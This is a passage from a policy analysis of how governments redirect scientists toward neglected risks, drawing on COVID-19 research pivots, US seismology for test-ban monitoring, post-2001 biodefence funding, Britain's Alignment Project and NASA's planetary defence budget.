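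Scientists in every field turned to COVID-19 within months, and many moved unusually far from their earlier research. The further they had moved, the less impact their COVID papers had. A lack of readers is unlikely to explain this, because interest in the subject was extremely high. The result is discouraging for a government that plans to rely on redirecting scientists once an emergency starts, and it suggests keeping some people in the relevant fields beforehand.

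Hill and colleagues found a substantial penalty at every career stage, and among scientists with both stronger and weaker records. Lost reputation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Readers may overlook a good paper by someone they have never heard of, but researchers at the start of their careers have hardly any reputation to leave behind, so they should suffer little if reputation were the only cause. The finding also counts against the idea that only mediocre scientists make large moves.

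Another explanation for the penalty is that scientists who change subject lack expertise in the new one. If so, collaborators should help, but the penalty persisted in larger teams and in papers with new co-authors. It also persisted when the work was funded. Lack of expertise could still be a cause, because the new co-authors may also be new to the subject. Papers with large pivots also drew less on well-established combinations of earlier work, as one might expect from people who do not yet know a field well.

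The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of the revised preprint. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the anonymous evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the method but had four concerns:

- the researchers had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough;
- the rewards might simply arrive later;
- journals' preferences might have changed over time;
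- the measure used journals instead of fields.

The concern about benefits is the most important one for catastrophic risk. Citations record what other scientists found useful, and a neglected subject has few scientists to cite its papers. A volcanologist who writes the first decent study of food supplies after a huge eruption could help a government greatly and still look unsuccessful in these data. Comparing papers within a broad field and year doesn't fully solve this, because papers in a small specialism may get few citations however good they are. But COVID-19 research was a large subject, so this objection cannot explain the penalty there.

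One plausible objection is that an individual scientist's rewards for changing subject may come late. Someone who moves may write a few weak papers while learning the new subject and then several good ones. Measuring the change by journals instead of fields could also overstate or understate it. A volcanologist who borrows a statistical method may cite unfamiliar journals without changing subject, while another who takes up a new question may go on citing the same general journals.

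Outsiders sometimes produce excellent work. Myers cites research by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, which found that when a leading life scientist dies early, scientists from neighbouring fields move in and their papers are disproportionately likely to be highly cited. These scientists chose when to move and what to work on, whereas one who moves for the funding may have no particular idea to contribute. The average penalty is therefore a reason to choose carefully whom to fund rather than to turn away every outsider.

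### Close neighbours move first

A funder that opens a new programme should expect most of its early applicants to come from closely related fields. Even without a targeted call, many of the physicists who joined the boom in dark matter research between 2000 and 2020 came from the study of neutrinos and the electroweak force, both close to it in subject and method. For a programme on engineered pandemics, the most likely applicants would be people who already study natural viruses.

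The first few grants are relatively cheap because they go to scientists who barely have to change subject, but this also makes them less valuable for redirecting science. These scientists might have done similar work anyway and can describe it in the funder's terms. A funder can reduce how far applicants have to move by writing a broad call for proposals, as the NIH did for Zika, but applicants may then choose the parts they already know. Funders could partly address this by comparing each proposal with the applicant's past papers and paying more for a real change. Myers's similarity score shows that such a comparison is possible, though applicants would soon learn which words make a proposal look like a change.

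When a subject has no closely related fields, a government may do better to find and hire the few people who have already moved into it than to pay others to switch.

### Are students and newcomers cheaper?

In principle, someone who has not yet specialised has less to give up. If supporting a doctoral student cost $100,000 a year for five years (an invented but reasonable figure), $4 million would pay for eight students. The American Economic Association also points out that changing scientists' research is costly once their careers have begun.

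The NIH data support this idea less than one might expect. Among the applications Myers used to study productivity, new investigators submitted 19.5 per cent of those to targeted calls and 25.9 per cent of those to open competitions, so targeted money attracted relatively fewer newcomers, at least in this form. But new investigators at the NIH usually already have a doctorate and a publication record, and often a laboratory. We can learn little about students from these figures because students cannot normally apply for these grants.

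Career incentives may explain some of scientists' reluctance to change subject. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* argues that scientists enter a niche hoping to gain reputation and leave if it brings none. On this view, they first focus on what they do best and branch out only later, when they have less to lose. A young researcher could therefore find a neglected subject easier to learn but riskier to take up.

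Job security seems to matter here. In a national survey for *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how hypothetical grants of varying size and length would affect their research. Only tenured professors said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks. Survey answers may differ from real choices, but these suggest that a longer grant alone would do little for someone whose contract is about to end. A fellowship that leads to a permanent post might do more. A government with an internal team can offer such posts itself, though students take several years to become useful.

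Early evidence suggests that AI is keeping scientists in established fields, though it might eventually make it cheaper for anyone to learn a new one. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article from an institute that supports foundational research, describes a January 2026 study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI to write papers published over three times as many as those who did not, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The papers predate the much more capable systems of late 2026, so the effect may since have changed.

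### How long a new field needs support

The fading of Myers's results suggests that a four-year programme will have little lasting effect unless the field can find other money. To see how long that takes, Snodin and Megan Kinniment examined ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, including RNA vaccines, quantum computing and fusion power. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and people without depending on one small group or source. Eight of the ten became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The fastest took 5 years and the slowest 63.

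Before a field became self-sustaining, it usually had funders who accepted a risk of failure, some early prototypes and a network of researchers in regular contact. Fields did not seem to need a famous advocate or strong government interest. It therefore seems sensible for a programme to pay for meetings and shared tools as well as individual projects. Linköping University's project *the origins of new disciplines in biology*, which covers 22 research areas over nearly two centuries, starts from the similar premise that a good idea also needs material and social investment.

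The 18-year figure is rough. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours gathering data on each field, and the same person judged both the conditions in a field and the year it succeeded. Some of the conditions are also almost guaranteed by their definition of success, since a field that can attract money and people will normally have funding and a network. Snodin and Kinniment chose fields they knew or could easily find out about, and Snodin warns that the results cannot establish causes. Catastrophic-risk research may need support for even longer, because much of it will never lead to a product a company can sell.

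Individual cases show that steady public money is neither always enough nor always essential. Quantum computing was a small theoretical subject, but it became self-sustaining within about two years of the publication of Shor's algorithm, which gave governments a strategic reason to care about it. Meat grown from animal cells took much longer. The Dutch government paid for much of the early research and then cut its funding, and in 2010 the field could still have faded away. By 2012, 30 laboratories were reportedly working on it, and a public tasting of a cultured hamburger followed in 2013. The Dutch programme had probably left behind people and methods that others could use.

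A funder could also pay for the change of subject directly. Myers knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratories' focus. Funders almost always expect new results, which leaves little time to retrain. A switching grant might cover a year's salary, some equipment and a placement with an established group, for far less than $4 million. Nobody knows how well this would work. To find out, a funder could choose at random among qualified applicants and check whether the winners were still working on the new subject after six or seven years, when the effect of an ordinary targeted grant would have faded.

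## What happened when governments funded seismology, biodefence and AI safety?

Governments have sometimes spent far more on a neglected subject than the $2 million or $3 million of a typical targeted call. The United States did so for seismology from 1959, because diplomats needed a way to detect underground nuclear tests, and for biodefence after the 2001 terrorist attacks. Britain has begun something similar for AI safety, on a much smaller scale. The American programmes are old enough to show what happened to the scientists, the neighbouring fields and the equipment after the initial surge in funding.

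### Why a test ban needed seismologists

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on banning all nuclear tests. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from an explosion in the air, and underwater sensors could detect one at sea. A deep underground explosion released no debris, so the only evidence would be the waves it sent through the ground, and earthquakes send out similar waves. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the talks, about ten earthquakes a day are as strong as the first fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957.

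The experts at the talks accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave should move the ground upward at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the first movement is upward at some stations and downward at others. The method needs clear records from several stations, and background noise can hide the first movement of a small event. Western delegates distrusted stations run by Soviet staff because swapping a few wires would make an explosion look like an earthquake.

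The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. Western delegates estimated that existing stations could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 20 kilotons or more, but only 5 per cent of those of one kiloton or more. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent at one kiloton would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations, which would identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons and above. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which Soviet experts put at about 20 a year and American experts at about 100. The two sides could not agree on whether a country could veto an inspection.

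All of this relied on data from a single nuclear test. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had detected the test only up to 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested. Barth, a historian of the dispute, found that Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data. With so little evidence, each side could hold the view that suited its government.

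### What the Berkner panel proposed

The United States carried out more underground tests in the autumn of 1958, and the new data led officials to reassess the compromise network. President Eisenhower's science advisers then appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find ways of improving the network without adding staffed stations. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) met for two days in January and picked out four promising methods:

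- Analysts could study slow surface waves as well as the first wave, which would identify at least a quarter of events of five kilotons or more as earthquakes.
- Governments could place unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart between the staffed ones in earthquake regions.
- Each staffed station could have about 100 seismometers instead of 10.
- Engineers could lower seismometers several thousand feet down a hole, where small signals might be ten times easier to detect.

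Most of these methods let analysts confidently identify some events as earthquakes, so inspectors did not have to visit those sites.

The panel expected that using ten times as many seismometers would improve the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of between 10^0.2 and 10^0.4, or about 1.6 to 2.5. If the noise at each instrument were independent, averaging *n* records would improve the ratio by a factor of √*n*, so ten times as many instruments would improve it by √10, or about 3.2. The panel's figure was lower because instruments in the same small area pick up some of the same noise. The panel also estimated that each staffed station would need about 35 unmanned ones, with equipment costing $10,000 to $30,000 apiece. That comes to $350,000 to $1.05 million per staffed station, not including the cost of building roads to the sites.

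The panel added that governments had given seismology less support than many other sciences, and that vigorous research would certainly bring improvements nobody could yet predict. It wanted new instruments at the world's existing stations within a year, even if the United States had to supply them alone. Several members were seismologists, whose field stood to gain from this advice, but the talks had already shown how little anyone knew. A second report in March listed many lines of fundamental research that might help.

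### What Vela Uniform bought

In September 1959 the Defense Department started a research programme called Vela and gave it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now DARPA. Vela Uniform was the part that dealt with underground explosions. In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a major expansion. According to *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961), spending rose from $10 million in one financial year to a rate of about $66 million in the next. The higher figure is more than $700 million at today's prices. Bates called it the largest earth-science project in the country.

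By the usual estimate, federal support for American seismology rose more than thirtyfold. If it rose to the $66 million, the government had previously been spending about $2 million a year. However, the $66 million also paid for experimental explosions and for work on inspecting suspicious sites. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) put total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or about $20 million a year. The lasting increase was therefore probably closer to tenfold, which is still very large for a small science.

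Before Vela, only a few tens of institutions around the world practised seismology. Their data were mostly paper records that outsiders rarely saw, and no single instrument could record both strong and weak signals. Vela paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which used the same instruments at stations in many countries so that scientists could directly compare records from different continents. It also paid for large groups of seismometers in the United States and Norway. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the agency also ran workshops and funded research abroad. The network was useful well beyond arms control, and geophysicists used its earthquake records as evidence for plate tectonics.

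Detection improved quickly. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although no government built the global system proposed in 1958. They estimate that with that system, monitoring would have been about ten times better than the American standard. But detection improved too late for the talks, because the three governments had already signed a treaty in 1963 that left underground tests legal. Nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of these tests over the next three decades, and diplomats did not agree on the text of a full ban until 1996.

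A National Academy of Sciences committee attributed much of seismology's growth to the Vela programme, but also pointed to the general expansion of science after the Second World War, oil exploration, and the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort in the late 1950s. Seismology would probably have grown somewhat without the military. It seems less likely that anyone else would have paid for identical instruments in dozens of countries within a few years, because no single university or oil company had much reason to.

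### What military money did to the field

The Pentagon paid for seismology research because it wanted to tell explosions from earthquakes. The research included much that any seismologist would want, such as better instruments and maps of the layers in the Earth's crust, but its priorities came from the treaty. In the university programme that the Air Force ran in the 1990s, officials gave high priority to distinguishing explosions from earthquakes and locating them, and the grants paid for studies of the ground beneath Eurasia, the Middle East and Africa. A civilian agency would probably have spent more on studying how earthquakes damage cities.

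The military also had less interest in maintaining equipment that mainly served civilian science. A National Academies panel later urged the government to give the US Geological Survey stable funding for newer global stations, and to add digital recording to about 50 of the stations that Vela had paid for. The newer stations probably lacked stable funding at the time, since the panel saw a need to recommend it.

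ARPA's spending on seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, a drop of about 86 per cent after inflation. It rose to $18 million in 1982, but a growing share went to monitoring stations and computer centres. Universities received about $6 million a year until 1983, so their share fell from three-quarters of the budget in 1979 to a third in 1982.

In 1990 Congress took some of ARPA's money to create the Air Force programme for university seismologists. The programme gave out about $3.3 million a year from 1993 to 1996 and made 57 grants or contracts in all, but it had budget trouble every year. According to the National Research Council, many leading seismologists chose not to take part. This suggests that researchers with other options may avoid a small, unreliable programme, however relevant its subject is.

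American support for basic university research on monitoring nuclear tests fell just after governments agreed to a ban that would need monitoring indefinitely. In 1995 and 1996, the main sources of money for outside research provided about $12 million a year. The Pentagon then merged its programmes and set aside $8.8 million for 1997, of which $7.1 million was for seismology. The Department of Energy cut its outside grants but kept $69.6 million for research at four national laboratories.

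### The biodefence boom

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* reported that spending on civilian biodefence rose eighteenfold, from $414 million that year to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Much of the research money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most work on infections. NIAID's biodefence budget rose from $33 million in 2000 to about fifty times that amount five years later.

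| Year | Biodefence budget | Other budget | Biodefence project grants | Other project grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $33 million | $1,744 million | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2002 | $187 million | $2,153 million | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (planned) | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 887 | 3,280 |

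These figures come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to critics. The 2003 figure excludes $371 million that Congress approved for buildings. According to Choi's *New biodefense research grants allocated*, NIAID paid for high-security laboratories as well as research projects, and promised $350 million over five years to eight regional centres that would study both bioterrorism agents and natural diseases such as West Nile virus.

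Biodefence was much easier to expand than seismology had been, because thousands of microbiologists already knew how to grow bacteria and test vaccines, and many could work on a listed pathogen without changing their methods. Tucker wrote that the money had attracted thousands of academic scientists. Switching was probably easy for many of them, which helped NIAID spend the money quickly and gave other microbiologists reason to worry about losing colleagues.

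### Did biodefence displace other microbiology?

In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter to the director of the NIH from more than 750 microbiologists. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organised it. The letter compared NIAID grants from 1996–2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005:

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change |
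|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | Fifteenfold |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% |
| Model microbes used in basic research | 490 | 289 | −41% |

The signatories said this diverted money from work of high importance to public health. NIAID replied that the counts were incomplete and raised three main objections.

The later period was eight months shorter than the earlier one. Scaling the later counts up to five years, on the rough assumption that NIAID makes awards evenly through the year, reduces the fall for model microbes to about 32 per cent and the fall for other disease-causing microbes to about 16 per cent. The difference in length therefore explains less than half of either decline.

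The letter also relied on a public database of searchable summaries of funded projects. An applicant may mention plague without studying the bacterium that causes it, so a search for "plague" finds too many grants. After 2001 applicants had an obvious reason to mention bioterrorism, which would have inflated the rise from 33 to 497. It is less clear how this would have produced a fall in the other subjects, unless grants were moved out of those groups whenever their summaries named a listed agent.

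NIAID's most serious objection was that the letter covered only four of the panels that review grant applications. By 2004, 30 panels were reviewing applications on how bacteria function, up from 21 in 2000. If the work had moved to other panels, the letter would have recorded a decline that never happened. NIAID said that when it counted every panel, the number of grants for this research rose significantly from 2003.

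NIAID's own figures are better evidence on whether biodefence took money from other research. Its non-biodefence budget grew by 52 per cent between 2000 and 2005. NIAID also argued that the new $1.5 billion would have gone to another department if the NIH had not received it. It added that biodefence money freed ordinary funds for other microbes by taking over the cost of some existing anthrax and plague research, which would mean that some of the work funded as biodefence was not new.

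But growth in NIAID's non-biodefence budget does not rule out a decline in bacteriology. That budget also covers HIV, immunology and many other subjects, so the total could easily hide a drop in one small field. The rising count of bacterial grants seems to include those paid for with biodefence money, so a scientist who moved from a harmless laboratory strain to a listed pathogen would be counted as a gain. NIAID's annual counts also evidently include grants already under way, because it made only 845 new non-biodefence awards in 2004 but reported 3,376 grants. A drop in new awards would therefore show up slowly in these counts.

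The number of non-biodefence grants fell by 198 between 2003 and 2005. NIAID blamed rising grant costs and a budget that was levelling off. The average grant cost 16 per cent more by the end of those two years, but overall prices rose by only about 6 per cent, so inflation explains less than half of the increase. NIAID could have funded more grants by making each one smaller.

In 2004 NIAID funded 25.9 per cent of biodefence applications and 23.5 per cent of others, which suggests that by then a bacteriologist had little to gain by switching to biodefence for better odds of funding. The odds may have been better in 2002 and 2003, when the budget was growing fastest.

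In *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, published in The Scientist, Miller presented both datasets and judged that they gave no clear picture. They address different questions. NIAID showed fairly convincingly that Congress had added money rather than moved it, while the letter gave weaker evidence that scientists had changed subjects. Testing for displacement would require following individual researchers from one subject to another, which neither did. NIAID did not deny the concern that people were leaving other fields, but replied that they were still contributing to knowledge of infectious disease.

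### Why anthrax papers became more expensive

The money did produce more research. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, found that after 2002 the number of papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus rose, more institutions took part, and new authors entered both fields. Many of the newcomers did not stay, however. Author turnover rose in these fields but not among scientists working on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium used for comparison. Morse (2015), a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, suggests in the review *Pathogen Security* that some of those who left may have been graduate students who had finished their degrees.

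The more striking change was in cost:

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* linked the change to two security laws passed after the attacks. The laws required laboratories holding dangerous microbes to register with the government and their staff to pass security checks. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40 per cent of researchers on regulated microbes said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20 per cent said the rules affected their collaborations.

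But the laws cannot explain the whole change, since *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive. If the same general pressures affected research on all three microbes, they raised the cost per paper 1.5-fold. After adjusting for that rise, anthrax papers were still 3.7 times as expensive as before, and Ebola papers 1.5 times. The same laws covered both, so either the laws affected anthrax research much more or something else caused the gap.

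One likely cause is that NIAID wanted research that would lead to vaccines and treatments. Palmore, Folkers and colleagues (2002), who worked at NIAID, described a strategy built around developing products quickly. Testing a vaccine in monkeys inside a high-security laboratory costs far more than studying a gene in a dish, and may produce one paper or none. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for the type of research or the price of animals. He adds that universities were asking scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants, which would have raised the cost of research on both regulated and unregulated microbes.

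The surge would also have lowered the ratio for a while. Suppose a hypothetical field receives $10 million a year and publishes 150 papers, or 15 per million. If its budget jumps to $50 million and new projects take three years to publish, the ratio immediately falls to 3 per million, even if every project is as productive as before. Newcomers also need time to learn, and a funder that makes several times as many grants will probably have to accept some weaker proposals.

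Because the funding surge and the security laws came at the same time, a comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot separate their effects. *Salmonella* would make a better comparison because it received biodefence money but was not covered by the security rules. NIAID's funding for *Salmonella* research rose by 270 per cent between 2000 and 2004. If *Salmonella* papers became as expensive as anthrax papers, the funding surge would be the more likely cause. If they did not, the laws would be.

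Papers are a poor measure of a programme meant to protect people from an attack. A stockpiled vaccine that cost $200 million and led to four papers could be worth more than a thousand articles on how anthrax spores form. But the figures from Dias and colleagues show that a budget can grow much faster than a field's output, which matters to any government that expects ten times the money to produce ten times the research.

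### The Alignment Project

Public funding for AI safety research is newer and much smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. By February 2026 the fund had chosen 60 projects and grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In 2004, NIAID spent that much on biodefence about every eight days.

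The money comes from governments, charities and companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and the average works out to about £450,000. Researchers could also get computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team.

The fund set out to attract outsiders, and UK AISI's call for applications welcomed people who were only beginning to explore the subject. It said the problem would need researchers who might never have considered it before. The process was easier for them than a typical grant competition. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, and the institute planned to choose a shortlist within a week. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a "research sponsor", according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application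 Guidance* (2025). This help would most benefit a newcomer with a good idea but little knowledge of the field. The payment terms were less generous. Teams were paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones, so a small group without a university's backing might have struggled to start.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. The project drew roughly 40 applications per $1 million of its launch budget, compared with about 10 per $1 million for the NIH calls that Myers studied. This comparison overstates the difference in demand, because an expression of interest takes less work than an NIH application and AI was an unusually fashionable subject. Even so, the project clearly attracted more researchers than it had money to fund.

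The successful projects come from fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The institute described three as examples:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system designed to be safe from the start.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
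- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way to make the training of AI models more predictable.

LawZero was already working on AI safety. The economists are in a sense new to the field, but they are applying tools they have used for years. Silverstein had already helped to develop the training method that the Stanford project will test. These researchers are changing their topic more than their methods, which should reduce the pivot penalty. That may also explain how a fund could attract senior academics with grants far below the $4 million that Myers's estimate suggests.

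It also makes it harder to know what the grants added. Silverstein and Ganguli might have tested their method anyway, perhaps more slowly or on smaller models. UK AISI has not published how many grantees had worked on alignment before, and there is no published test of how much of the work would have happened without the money. The institute could run one fairly cheaply. It turned down 41 shortlisted proposals that its staff had already helped to improve, and in 2027 it could check how many of those teams went ahead with other funding or none. Comparing them with the winners whom reviewers had scored only slightly higher would give a reasonable estimate of what the grants changed.

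The AI Security Institute had tried smaller schemes before. In October 2024 it offered up to £200,000 per project for research on making society resilient to AI. It announced 20 awards the following April, so the scheme cost at most £4 million. In November 2024 it also offered bounties for new tests of dangerous AI capabilities. For these schemes too, no one has published a test of whether the funding led to work that would not have happened otherwise.

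The Alignment Project's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August it said on its website, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Most of the first projects had barely begun, so a pause to see how they went would have been defensible. But announcing a round and then dropping it is a bad way to treat people whom a funder wants to persuade to change field, because anyone who had already prepared an application could not submit it.

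### How the three programmes compare

| | Seismology | Biodefence | AI alignment in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Field grew greatly, no good count | Many entered, many left | Some among the winners, no count |
| Output | Met the 1963 detection standard by the late 1960s | More papers, but far fewer per dollar | Too early to judge |
| Displacement | Not measured | Budget was additional, movement of people disputed | Not measured |
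| What remained | Stations, data and a larger science | Laboratories and a continuing programme | Projects under way, no second round yet |

The difference in output partly reflects how precisely each government could say what it wanted. American negotiators could name the smallest explosion that a network had to detect, and seismologists could measure how close they were to detecting it. NIAID could at least count vaccines and drugs. Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent because they still disagree about what evidence would show that a highly capable AI system is under control. The Alignment Project can report papers and milestones, but a government could fund it for ten years without knowing how close it was to its goal.

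How much a programme displaces other research probably depends most on where its people come from. Seismology was so small in 1959 that most of the people it needed had to be either new students or scientists from large subjects such as physics, where their loss would matter little. Biodefence drew on microbiologists who already studied related organisms, so if it displaced anything, the loss fell on a few neighbouring specialisms. The Alignment Project recruits from several big fields at once, and 60 projects are too few to harm economics or mathematics. A larger programme could do more harm, because it might compete with the institute and the AI companies for the same machine-learning researchers.

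None of the three funders set out to track the people it attracted, even though each wanted to build up a field. The best evidence on newcomers comes from Dias and colleagues, outsiders who counted authors' names years later. A funder could do much better by recording at the start what all applicants, including those it turns down, have previously worked on, and checking their subjects again after five years.

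Equipment outlasted the funding surges better than research grants did. Scientists kept using Vela's stations long after ARPA had cut its research budget by three-quarters. Biodefence funding left two national laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens, in Texas and Massachusetts, and NIH was still offering money to operate them almost two decades after the anthrax letters. NIH had also kept smaller regional laboratories in a biodefence network. But equipment has running costs, and a laboratory soon becomes useless without maintenance, so a government that builds one also commits itself to years of spending it may not have planned.

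The Alignment Project is leaving behind very little equipment, because its researchers rent computing power by the hour. Their work will mostly produce papers, software and experience. The programme therefore costs little to stop and is easy to restart, but nearly everything it has paid for is the expertise of people who will need another grant when the current one ends.

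## How did NASA's asteroid programme grow, and what did it achieve?

NASA spent $3.7 million looking for dangerous asteroids in 2009. By 2024 its budget for what it calls planetary defence, protecting the Earth from asteroids and comets, was almost $300 million. Over that period NASA changed an asteroid's orbit and began building a space telescope to find more asteroids. Its progress is easier to judge than that of most work on catastrophic risk, because Congress set a deadline for finding a specified share of the dangerous objects.

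### Targets without money

In the early 1990s Congress asked NASA how to speed up the search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits come within about 50 million kilometres of the Earth's. NASA proposed a network of six large telescopes, according to *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history by NASA staff members Landis, Johnson and Fast. The network, which was never built, would have cost about $50 million for equipment and another $10 million to $15 million a year to run.

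Interest revived in July 1994, when the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years, because a collision with one could cause a global catastrophe. NASA could not afford new telescopes, so it adapted old ones that astronomers rarely used. It reached the target at the end of 2010, about two years late.

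Congress had already set NASA a harder target in 2005, when it passed a law requiring the agency to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region. It is much harder to see than a kilometre-wide asteroid because it reflects only about a fiftieth as much light, given the same surface and distance.

The law provided no funding. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, found that the search had less than $4 million a year for the next five years, less than NASA headquarters' staff travel budget.

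### How the budget grew

Dreier's figures end in 2019. Later ones come from the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit of the programme, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), and from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). For 2026, AGU (2025), a society of earth and space scientists, reported that a bill in Congress included $341 million for planetary defence, including $300 million for the new space telescope, NEO Surveyor. Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026) reports that the final law gave the telescope the same $300 million, so the total was probably close to $341 million.

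| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | Dreier |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | Dreier |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | Dreier |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | Dreier |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | Dreier |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | Dreier |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | Dreier |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | Dreier |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Dreier |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | Dreier |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | Dreier |
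| 2023 | – | 135.5 | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2024 | – | 296.7 | NASA |
| 2026 | 304.2 | About 341 | NASA, AGU |

NASA's planetary defence budget grew more than fortyfold between 2009 and 2019, but most of the increase after 2014 paid for spacecraft. Excluding the NEO Surveyor space telescope, the 2024 budget was $41 million, almost the same as the entire 2014 budget and about a quarter less after inflation. That money has to cover the ground-based telescopes, which have made nearly all the discoveries.

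House appropriators have proposed at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor in fiscal year 2027, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. AGU (2026) reports that the money is meant to keep the launch on schedule.

### Dreier's explanation

Casey Dreier is head of space policy at The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. In *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, his slides for a 2023 conference, he argues that "external events drive policy" and "internal events drive funding".

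The dates fit the first line well. An asteroid passed close to the Earth in 1989, and Congress ordered a study the following year. The comet hit Jupiter four years before the target for kilometre-sized asteroids. The asteroid Apophis made a close approach in 2004, a year before the law on 140-metre objects. None of these events led to much funding.

According to Dreier, funding came when asteroids were useful for something else NASA or Congress wanted. In 2009 a review of human spaceflight called NASA's plan to return astronauts to the Moon unsustainable and suggested a near-Earth asteroid as one possible destination. The next budget request cancelled the Moon programme and asked for $20.8 million to search for near-Earth objects, more than five times the previous request. NASA explained that some of the objects might be destinations for astronauts.

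The 2014 request doubled the search budget to about $40 million. NASA now wanted a robotic spacecraft to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could study it. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid.

The third increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a mission to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid. In 2017 Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to manage. Congress began funding DART that year, two years before NASA formally proposed it. In 2017 and 2018 Congress gave planetary defence $36 million more than the White House had requested. By 2019 DART accounted for $98 million of the $157 million planetary defence budget.

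The evidence for the crewed missions' influence is stronger than the evidence for the laboratory's. NASA linked the search to astronauts in its budget documents, although an agency asking for money will naturally mention every possible use for it. Dreier bases his case for the laboratory on timing and location, and says only that its needs were the likely reason for Congress's interest. His employer lobbies for planetary defence, but this probably doesn't bias him towards his conclusion, since a campaigner would gain more from showing that public pressure worked.

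### Did the Chelyabinsk meteor bring in the money?

On 15 February 2013, a meteor about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs, injuring more than 1,000 people. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* says the explosion "galvanized interest" in the threat. NASA's search budget doubled in the 2014 fiscal year, but the meteor may not have been the reason.

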